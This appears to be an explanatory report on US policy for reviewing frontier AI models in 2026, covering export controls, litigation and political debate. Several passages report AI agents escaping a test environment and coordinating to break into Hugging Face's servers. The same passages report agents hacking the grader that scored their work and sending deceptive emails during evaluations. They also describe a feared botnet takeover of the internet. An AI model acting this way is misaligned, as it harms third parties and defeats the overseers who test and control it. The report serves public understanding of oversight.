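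By the time the 30 days end on 11 November, the company and the officials have agreed on some partners, perhaps a software maker, a group of banks and a power company. The partners use the model to search their own systems for flaws. One of them finds a serious flaw in a program that thousands of other organisations also use and reports it to GOLD EAGLE, which confirms it and helps release a patch. The public gets the model on 1 December, 20 days after the partners did.

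The order is less clear about what happens if officials decide on day 29 that a model is too dangerous to release. The threshold determines which models they examine, but the order sets no standard that those models must meet and gives officials no power to extend the review or demand changes. They could ask the company to wait, or look for another law that would require it to.

Neither the government nor the company has to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered in early September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review, and called the process "productive".

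### What the test leaves out

The benchmark in the order measures only hacking ability. A model that could coach a novice through making a dangerous virus, but was mediocre at breaking into computers, would not reach the threshold. This gap may be smaller in practice, because the strongest general-purpose models tend to be good at both biology and hacking. Officials who have a covered model for 30 days could also test whether it helps with biological weapons, which CAISI works on, but Trump did not tell them to.

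The August framework may be broader than the order. According to Axios' sources, the framework covers closed models that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks. The last two criteria are not clearly defined, so officials could interpret them to include or exclude biology.

Loss of control is harder to assess with this kind of test. Hacking ability is relevant, since a system that can break into computers is harder to contain, but a high score does not show whether a model will use that ability against its developer's instructions.

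In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped an internal testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' activity and found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack, according to Protect Democracy. Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers traced the episode to early May, when agents stuck on security tasks began leaving notes for one another.

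A review just before launch would come too late to prevent an incident like this, which happened during the company's own testing. Officials have encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, which makes sense because testers learn more from the version that customers will use. But a company may have been running the model internally for months by then. If Nolan has read the limits on staff access correctly, they would apply only during the review.

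Testers can still notice loss of control during a cyber test if they watch for it. When the UK's AI Security Institute ran cyber evaluations in July, it recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They included sending deceptive emails and creating fake identities on the software site GitHub. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards, so ordinary users would not have seen quite the same behaviour. American officials have not said whether they look for such actions.

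Trump did address control in a separate memorandum on 5 June, but only for the government's own national security systems. He wanted the AI adopted for those systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service.

The framework also leaves out open-weight models, and reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. This makes little difference for Chinese models, because their developers are unlikely to volunteer for an American review. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of two Chinese models in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

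The exclusion is harder to defend for American developers who publish their weights. They could submit a model before release as easily as anyone else, and a head start for defenders matters more when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. Some of these developers are unhappy about the exclusion because, they told Nolan, customers might come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Others noted that companies trying to catch up with the leaders would face fewer obstacles.

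### The secret framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Trump had classified the benchmark and the threshold in his order, but not the framework, and many observers expected to read it. An official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the administration would not "broadcast" documents to the world just because they were unclassified.

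The next day officials briefed a group of companies on the document and told them it would stay private. At the same meeting they announced plans for a public event to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Companies that were not invited did not learn what was in the document. Allied governments did not know whether they could become trusted partners, as Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

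On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the text under the Freedom of Information Act, and it sued them on 1 September. The government sent 132 pages in mid-September, but they revealed very little, as Marcus (2026) noted in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October, Cairncross' office replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The office had not changed its position by early November.

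The government did have to list what it was withholding, and the list is informative. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes three kinds of record:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, includes a discussion of legal authority. The government offered no other record on the legal basis for the framework or GOLD EAGLE.
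- Another 28 records, nearly all of them emails to AI companies, identify trusted partners whom officials had cleared to use a covered model early. The oldest dates from 25 June.

So officials were already clearing partners five weeks before they finished the rules for doing so.

Cairncross' office argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partner lists came from customer lists that companies had supplied in confidence. That is a reasonable argument for protecting the partners' names, since a published list would show foreign spies where to look for an unreleased model. Some passages of the framework, such as those on how officials store the models, could also help someone steal them.

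The argument for withholding all seven pages is much weaker. The national security exemption covers only information that the government has properly classified, and in August a White House official referred to the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it since. They also claimed an exemption for internal advice. That exemption normally protects discussion before a decision, not the resulting rules, although the privilege for a president's own communications is broader.

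Protect Democracy is asking for the procedure, the terms and the criteria for choosing partners, but not the benchmark or the threshold. It argues that without this information Congress cannot oversee the scheme and a rejected company cannot learn why it was rejected. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* similarly proposes that officials redact the details that could help an attacker and publish the rest. It points out that secrecy may lead people to attribute an approval to political favours or a refusal to a political grudge.

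Critics who otherwise disagree about AI regulation have made much the same complaint. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, objected that a rulebook only tech companies can read "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected a policy "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's. Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's co-sponsor, told Fortune that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it.

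Secrecy could also weaken the scheme, which works only if developers volunteer. People in the industry told Semafor that firms left out of the briefing might not take part because they do not know what they would be agreeing to.

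## How did the government come to restrict particular models in 2026?

The Trump administration restricted particular models before it had finished its voluntary framework for reviewing them. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. By then Anthropic was suing the Pentagon over a separate attempt to exclude it from military work. People who doubt the official reasons for the June controls usually cite that dispute first.

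### The dispute over military use

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025, under a usage policy written for government customers. That September, the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* takes this history from the company's court filing.

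The government rejected any restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth concluded that Anthropic could not be trusted and might manipulate its models to undermine the military's use of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Armed forces that depend on a model need to know that it will carry out a lawful order. But a contract allowing "all lawful uses" would set no limits beyond the law at the time, which can change after both sides have signed.

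Trump ordered federal agencies to sever ties with Anthropic, and Hegseth then labelled the company a supply chain risk, MeriTalk reported. The formal notices, dated 4 March, relied on two procurement laws. The label stops defence contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon. The government normally reserves it for firms tied to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

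Anthropic challenged the two notices in separate courts on 9 March, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation on 26 March, calling the Pentagon's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). On 27 August she struck the designation down, finding that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no articulable basis for believing that it would sabotage its model. Her ruling lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude, but not turn a disagreement over contract terms into a wider blacklist (Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

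The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery. But the majority thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

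That reasoning could apply to almost any software supplier, since suppliers design their products and can update them. The majority also relied on the restrictions built into Claude and on past refusals of government tasks, although Anthropic had since fixed those. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

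Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Until it does, the one surviving designation keeps Claude out of contractors' Pentagon work, though other federal agencies can still use it.

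The Pentagon's own conduct casts some doubt on the claim of an urgent danger. It used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites. In September it was still moving its classified work to other models and aimed to finish by October (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But replacing a system in wartime takes time, so officials may still have meant what they said.

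Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two limits in Anthropic's filing. He may have been describing the company's ordinary terms rather than its last offer.

### The export controls of 12 June

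Anthropic's relations with the White House had meanwhile improved. Officials described a 17 April meeting with the company as "productive and constructive", and they were moving to give federal agencies access to Mythos, its cyber-capable model. When reporters asked Trump about the meeting, he said "I have no idea" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026)).

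Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against cyber misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive work.

At 5:21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, 2026). The requirement covered the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), the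 Associated Press called the requirement the government's most significant step so far to restrict advanced AI.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models (Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). A partner company had also reported a weakness in Fable's safeguards.

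Anthropic disputed how serious the weakness was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), it complained that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new frontier releases. Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but wanted Congress to create it by statute, with a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

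The administration gave the public no official explanation that week. Rep. Liccardo's office published a letter in which lawmakers asked for one.

### What Trump said

Trump's fullest comments came in an interview with Axios on 18 June, after meeting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in France. The interviewer asked whether the company or Amodei threatened national security. Trump replied that they currently did not, "but a week ago, maybe" (Axios (2026)).

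Trump said "we didn't like what they were doing" but added that Amodei had responded quickly and "very responsibly", according to California Insider. He did not say what he had disliked. When asked about using the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, he said he had "the power to use a lot of things" but was not sure he would have to (iTnews' *Trump no longer views Anthropic as national security threat*).

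The president made these remarks while settling a dispute. A developer would learn from them that a fast, cooperative response helps, but would learn little about what makes a model too dangerous to sell.

### How the controls ended

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but left Fable 5 blocked. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline.

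Anthropic had retrained one of its filters in the meantime. The company says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) that the new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also stops harmless coding requests more often.

Lutnick also cited commitments by Anthropic, including to look for security risks and deal with them proactively (DW). Anthropic's own list is longer:

- For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to both the model and its safeguards.
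- It will quickly tell the government about serious ways around those safeguards, and let officials test the fixes.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research and government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard.

These voluntary measures largely continued work that Anthropic had been doing with federal testers for nearly two years, though the promise of computing power and dedicated staff was new. The company announced them on the day the government lifted a compulsory measure. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". Some of Anthropic's partners did not yet have Mythos 5, and the company was still coordinating with the government over when they could have it.

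### Was the June order legal?

Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for using the regulation, but finds two steps in his argument that the department had never taken before.

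He treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas earlier rules had covered weights or source code. He also treated using a model over the internet as an export. When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, they receive an answer, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no code or technology changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

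The order's scope is also hard to reconcile with its stated purpose. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national, including a Canadian accountant or a British engineer at Anthropic. Officials could reply that a spy can open an account from anywhere. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the official list of controlled items does not provide a firmer basis for the order. Biden's January 2025 export rule would have provided the category for model weights, but Trump's officials had rescinded it.

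A customer with employees in Canada asked a court to strike the order down, and Lutnick withdrew the controls while that case was pending.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the department's export control bureau, defended the action before a House committee on 14 July. He would not confirm reports that a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted it. He said the action "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global (2026)). He confirmed that there had been no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler's department does not need their agreement to send a company a letter saying that it needs a licence.

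### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, instead announced the "bad news" that the company was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI had shared the partners' names with officials. It called the limited release a "short-term step" while it helped the administration develop a repeatable process for later models. On 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

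Anthropic received a legal order after its models were already on sale, while OpenAI agreed to a request before launch. Anthropic's recall was much more disruptive for users than OpenAI's delay, because customers who had built products on Fable lost them overnight, whereas nobody outside OpenAI's partner group yet depended on GPT-5.6.

Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided for themselves who got early access to their models, but officials soon took a larger part in those decisions. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the change. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve companies' releases.

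### Does this amount to licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress makes the most detailed case that the voluntary scheme works as a licensing system. He concedes that no single step created such a system, but argues that officials now decide which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and, in practice, when the public can use it. After seeing what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to hold GPT-5.6 back for two weeks, and Conner thinks every developer will have drawn the same lesson. If he is right, companies may feel unable to refuse even though the scheme is formally voluntary.

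Kessler's testimony is better evidence for this than anything that happened in June. A congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward, and the answer was a polite threat. Kessler, who administers export controls, said that any company staying outside the June 2026 order's process now knew that officials had "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models, according to S&P Global.

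Some who agree with Conner are not his usual allies. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had predicted when Trump signed the order that it would work as involuntary preapproval. The think tank considered this confirmed within the month. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the outcome "the worst version" of a licensing regime because officials acted after release and without an agreed threshold.

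The administration can point out that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. David Sacks wrote that officials had agreed to apply it only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", and not to every new version (CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*). Kessler presented the controls on Anthropic as a step towards industry standards, according to MLex's *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*. The delays were also short compared with the years that a new drug or reactor design can spend under review. Fable 5 was back in under three weeks, and GPT-5.6 reached the public after about two.

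The disclaimer is a weaker defence than it looks, because it covers only one section of the order and Lutnick relied on other laws. The speed of the releases is a better argument, but it mostly shows that the system has been lenient so far, since approving every application within a month is still regulation.

Conner's case also has a gap. He writes that the administration is punishing companies for not complying with its requests, but the events of June don't show this. Anthropic says it spent the weeks before launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, and the framework that it might have bypassed did not exist until August. The company cooperated and lost its product anyway, which is arguably worse for developers, because with a licence Anthropic would at least have known that it was safe to launch.

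For now, "licensing" makes the arrangement sound more established than it is, since it has no published criteria, formal decision or appeal. But companies are less free to ignore it than "voluntary" suggests. It would settle the matter if a developer declined a review, released a powerful model and suffered no consequences, but neither company tried that in June.

Conner (2026) returned to the subject in October with *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, asking which models the framework covers, who has access to the text, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters in practice because Britain's AI Security Institute was among the testers of Fable 5 before its release.

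Nearly all of these critics accept that the government should have some power to stop a release. Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. He worries that without those limits a president could, for example, name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, also accepts review before release in principle. She points out that export rules on encryption have long used published thresholds, such as key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret.

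### Security fears or hostility to one company?

Several pieces of evidence suggest that the government acted out of hostility toward Anthropic. Judge Lin found that officials had set out to make an example of the company. Trump said "we didn't like what they were doing," Lutnick's letter lacked detail, and the government gave an hour and a half's notice. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. Kessler told Congress that assessing models was CAISI's job. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both Fable's original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

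But Lin had ruled three months earlier, on a different department's action under a different law. The complaints were also nearly opposite, since the Pentagon objected that Anthropic restricted Claude too much, while the Commerce Department feared that Anthropic's safeguards restricted Fable too little. Both complaints might come from a government looking for any excuse, or from two departments with different jobs.

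The government also had real grounds for concern. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Officials were reportedly worried about unauthorised Chinese access as well as the partner's warning (Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon*). They lifted the controls once Anthropic changed its filter. They had also spent the spring trying to get Mythos into federal agencies, which suggests they did not only want to hurt the company.

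Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the restriction of GPT-5.6 showed the government was not singling Anthropic out. The restriction is good evidence of this, though not conclusive, because officials criticized for targeting Anthropic had a reason to be seen treating its main rival the same way.

Security fears probably explain why the government acted, but they explain much less about how it acted. It banned foreign users worldwide without publishing a reason, which was a blunt response to a weakness that Anthropic fixed in under three weeks. Bad relations with Anthropic may have made officials quicker to issue an order when a request would have been enough. A request was enough for OpenAI two weeks later, although by then every developer had seen the government issue an order.

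## How did Trump answer the warnings of September 2026?

In June 2026 officials had feared that a powerful model would fall into the wrong hands. By September some developers of such models were warning that the next ones might be impossible to control. Reporters asked Trump about those warnings several times in one week. He replied that he was not worried about extinction and that the real danger was losing to China.

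### What prompted the questions

Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that during the summer OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and accessed real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. The better-known case was the July attack on Hugging Face.

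That attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but the agents' behavior alarmed Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the "grader" scoring their work.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI that outperforms people at every kind of thinking. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

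Coxon's account is better evidence of the mood inside AI companies than of any particular failure. He had spent only four months at Anthropic and had not seen it compromise safety to beat a competitor, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He worried that as the race tightened, people under that pressure would "have to cut corners". He left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which makes him a poor fit for sceptics' suspicion that AI companies talk up the danger to make their products seem all-powerful.

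Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He was worried about the Hugging Face attack, and also that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were now helping to build their successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as those in July, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He estimated the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

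He did not ask for a halt. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He now wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, and he proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way.
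2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the "right path forward" (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the automation of AI research (NDTV, *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO*).

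Others distrusted Amodei's motives. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. The company did want more than voluntary restraint, and its policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require testing and let the government block the most advanced models if they proved unsafe.

### What Trump said

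Trump gave his first widely quoted answer on 10 September, two days after Coxon resigned. As he left Dallas, reporters asked whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, according to Business Standard. He said he was concerned about what would happen "if we don't win AI", and that the United States was about a year ahead of China.

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, reporters asked Trump at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he answered, but he blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) notes that he did not say who they were. He added that they were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to the Associated Press's *Trump downplays the need to check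 AI development*. On the flight home, a reporter asked whether he was trying to minimise the risks. "I'm not downplaying," he said, and he predicted that AI would be "more good than bad, but by a lot".

Trump went further on social media the next morning, 14 September, writing that the only control AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country already had one. He said a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China, and warned "Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. In a second post he wrote, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" Vice President JD Vance told reporters the same day that Americans should not be "scared of anything". He also said that companies begging for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026).

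Trump allowed for guardrails on Sunday and dismissed them on Monday. He did not withdraw the guardrails he had already created, and the June 2026 order stayed in force. His advisers were less dismissive than he was in his posts. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, expected officials to meet that week to discuss what to do next.

The midterm elections were less than two months away, which gave both parties reasons to simplify their positions on AI. Barack Obama, who had joked in 2016 about pulling the plug on a dangerous AI, was now urging Democrats to campaign on "our plan for safety" as well as on jobs and children.

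Later in the month Trump complained to the United Nations that the word "artificial" made intelligence sound fake. On 29 September, two weeks after calling himself the only guardrail that AI needed, he hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch at the White House to discuss AI risks. He signed the 2026 accord on AI safeguards with six of them.

### What the "Super Intelligence" order changes

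A few hours after the lunch, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". His stated reason was that today's systems far exceed what anyone imagined when scientists coined the old term 70 years ago. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text of the order.

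Trump told reporters more simply that "Artificial Intelligence is like fake news," according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. The name may also have been meant to help with public opinion. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

The order changes the wording of official letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or earlier presidential orders, and a president cannot change the wording of a statute. The order places no duties on companies, creates no tests and funds no research.

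It also leaves the legal definition unchanged, so "Super Intelligence" now means what federal law already called artificial intelligence. That is broadly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, which includes spam filters. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress to consider.

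The term's main drawback is that it causes confusion. Simon Coghlan, a digital ethics lecturer at the University of Melbourne, objected that it exaggerates what AI can do now, according to The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*. Specialists need a word for systems that surpass people at everything, because many of the worst fears are about those systems. Senator Bernie Sanders, for instance, said after Coxon's resignation that he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. An official who follows the order would use almost the same word for the systems Sanders wants to ban and for a program that sorts email.

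### Does leading in AI make a country safe?

Trump's favourite line that month was "whoever wins AI, wins". Taken literally, it is about power, and few of the people he was arguing with would dispute that it matters who leads in AI. Amodei, for example, wants democracies to stay as far ahead of autocracies as possible.

Trump also suggested in Ireland that winning would help deal with the risks, according to the Associated Press. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force set up in October, made a more careful case for staying ahead. He named Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China and said, "We need to stay ahead of them." But he also said the country had to "lead and lead responsibly", according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. His task force set up committees on reporting and responding to incidents,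 protecting critical infrastructure, and law enforcement.

The idea that being first makes risks easier to handle has some merit. The country with the best model is the first to learn what it can do. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the country's defenders get the head start that the June 2026 order was meant to give them. The leading country also has time to spare for testing, while a country that is behind may feel that it cannot stop to test anything.

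But this mostly protects against other people's AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a leading American company, and they would have been no easier to control if China had been five years behind. If misaligned models are dangerous, the country with the most advanced AI faces the danger first and can't learn from others' mistakes.

A country can also lose its lead through theft. Clayton cited the case of an OpenAI employee whom the FBI had arrested for allegedly hiding a recording device in a company conference room, though he did not say that a foreign state was behind it. If a rival can steal a model's weights, it may gain a dangerous capability soon after the leading country develops it. A lead therefore makes a country safer only if it uses the time to test and protect its models.

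### Would safeguards cost the lead?

House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed with Trump about the danger of falling behind. He wanted "some guardrails", but said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China".

The burden on developers depends on the safeguard. Guarding model weights takes little time away from development and protects the lead over Chinese companies. An embedded evaluator takes up some of the staff's attention. A government review before release takes about a month, and Trump had already set one up. Johnson's and Trump's warnings apply much better to a deliberate slowdown, which shrinks the lead every month if Chinese companies keep going.

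Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead and halve their speed, while Chinese companies continue at the old American pace. The gap shrinks by half a month every month, so China catches up after 24 months. In that time the Americans make 12 months' worth of progress, which gives them 12 extra months for safety work. A gentler slowdown would last longer but gain the same total. In this simple model, the extra time a country can gain before its rival catches up equals its initial lead.

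The one-year lead that Trump estimated would therefore be just long enough for the lower end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Trump gave no source for his estimate, and other evidence from 2026 points to a smaller gap. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, and Chinese developers make many of the best open-weight models. This is only a rough guide to China's position, because it compares publicly available models. The leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so a one-year lead can't be ruled out.

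Trump's claim of a comfortable lead weakens his case against slowing down. If the lead is a year, he has less reason to say that caution is too risky for the country. He is right that a long slowdown by American companies alone would give up the lead if it is nearer to four months.

The calculation also assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. The US government has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems. To the extent that Chinese developers copy American models, an American slowdown would slow them too. Amodei wants to widen the gap by limiting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and improving protection against copying, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A larger lead would give democracies "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively",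 he wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

An agreement with China would remove most of the drawback of slowing down. David Sacks said that China had "already rejected" slowing down and that nobody could check whether it kept a promise. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). This is a serious objection to Amodei's third step, and Amodei accepts that verification would be hard. It doesn't apply to his first step, because evaluators can work inside American companies whatever China does. There was also still Chinese interest in talks. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a conference in Beijing that week that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" a dialogue on AI.

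Trump raised a different cost in his "Golden Goose" post. Spending on AI had accounted for a large share of American economic growth in his second term, and share prices slipped on the morning of 14 September at the prospect of a slower build-out. A real slowdown would probably hurt investors and some workers. That is a reason to compare its cost with the damage it might prevent, which Trump did not try to do.

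### Are existing powers enough?

Trump wrote on 14 September, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" He added that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things.

He had a point about speed, since in June the Commerce Department used existing laws to get two models taken offline in about 90 minutes, far faster than Congress could have acted. The Federal Trade Commission had also opened a consumer protection inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI that summer. Sacks told the companies that they also faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack.

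Each of these powers has a gap in the area that the September warnings described most specifically. Criminal law works best against a person who meant to break in, but by Amodei's account nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Export controls limit who may use a model, but they don't govern how a company supervises one it is testing in its own data centre, where the July attack began. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, but a developer can lose control of a model without deceiving anyone.

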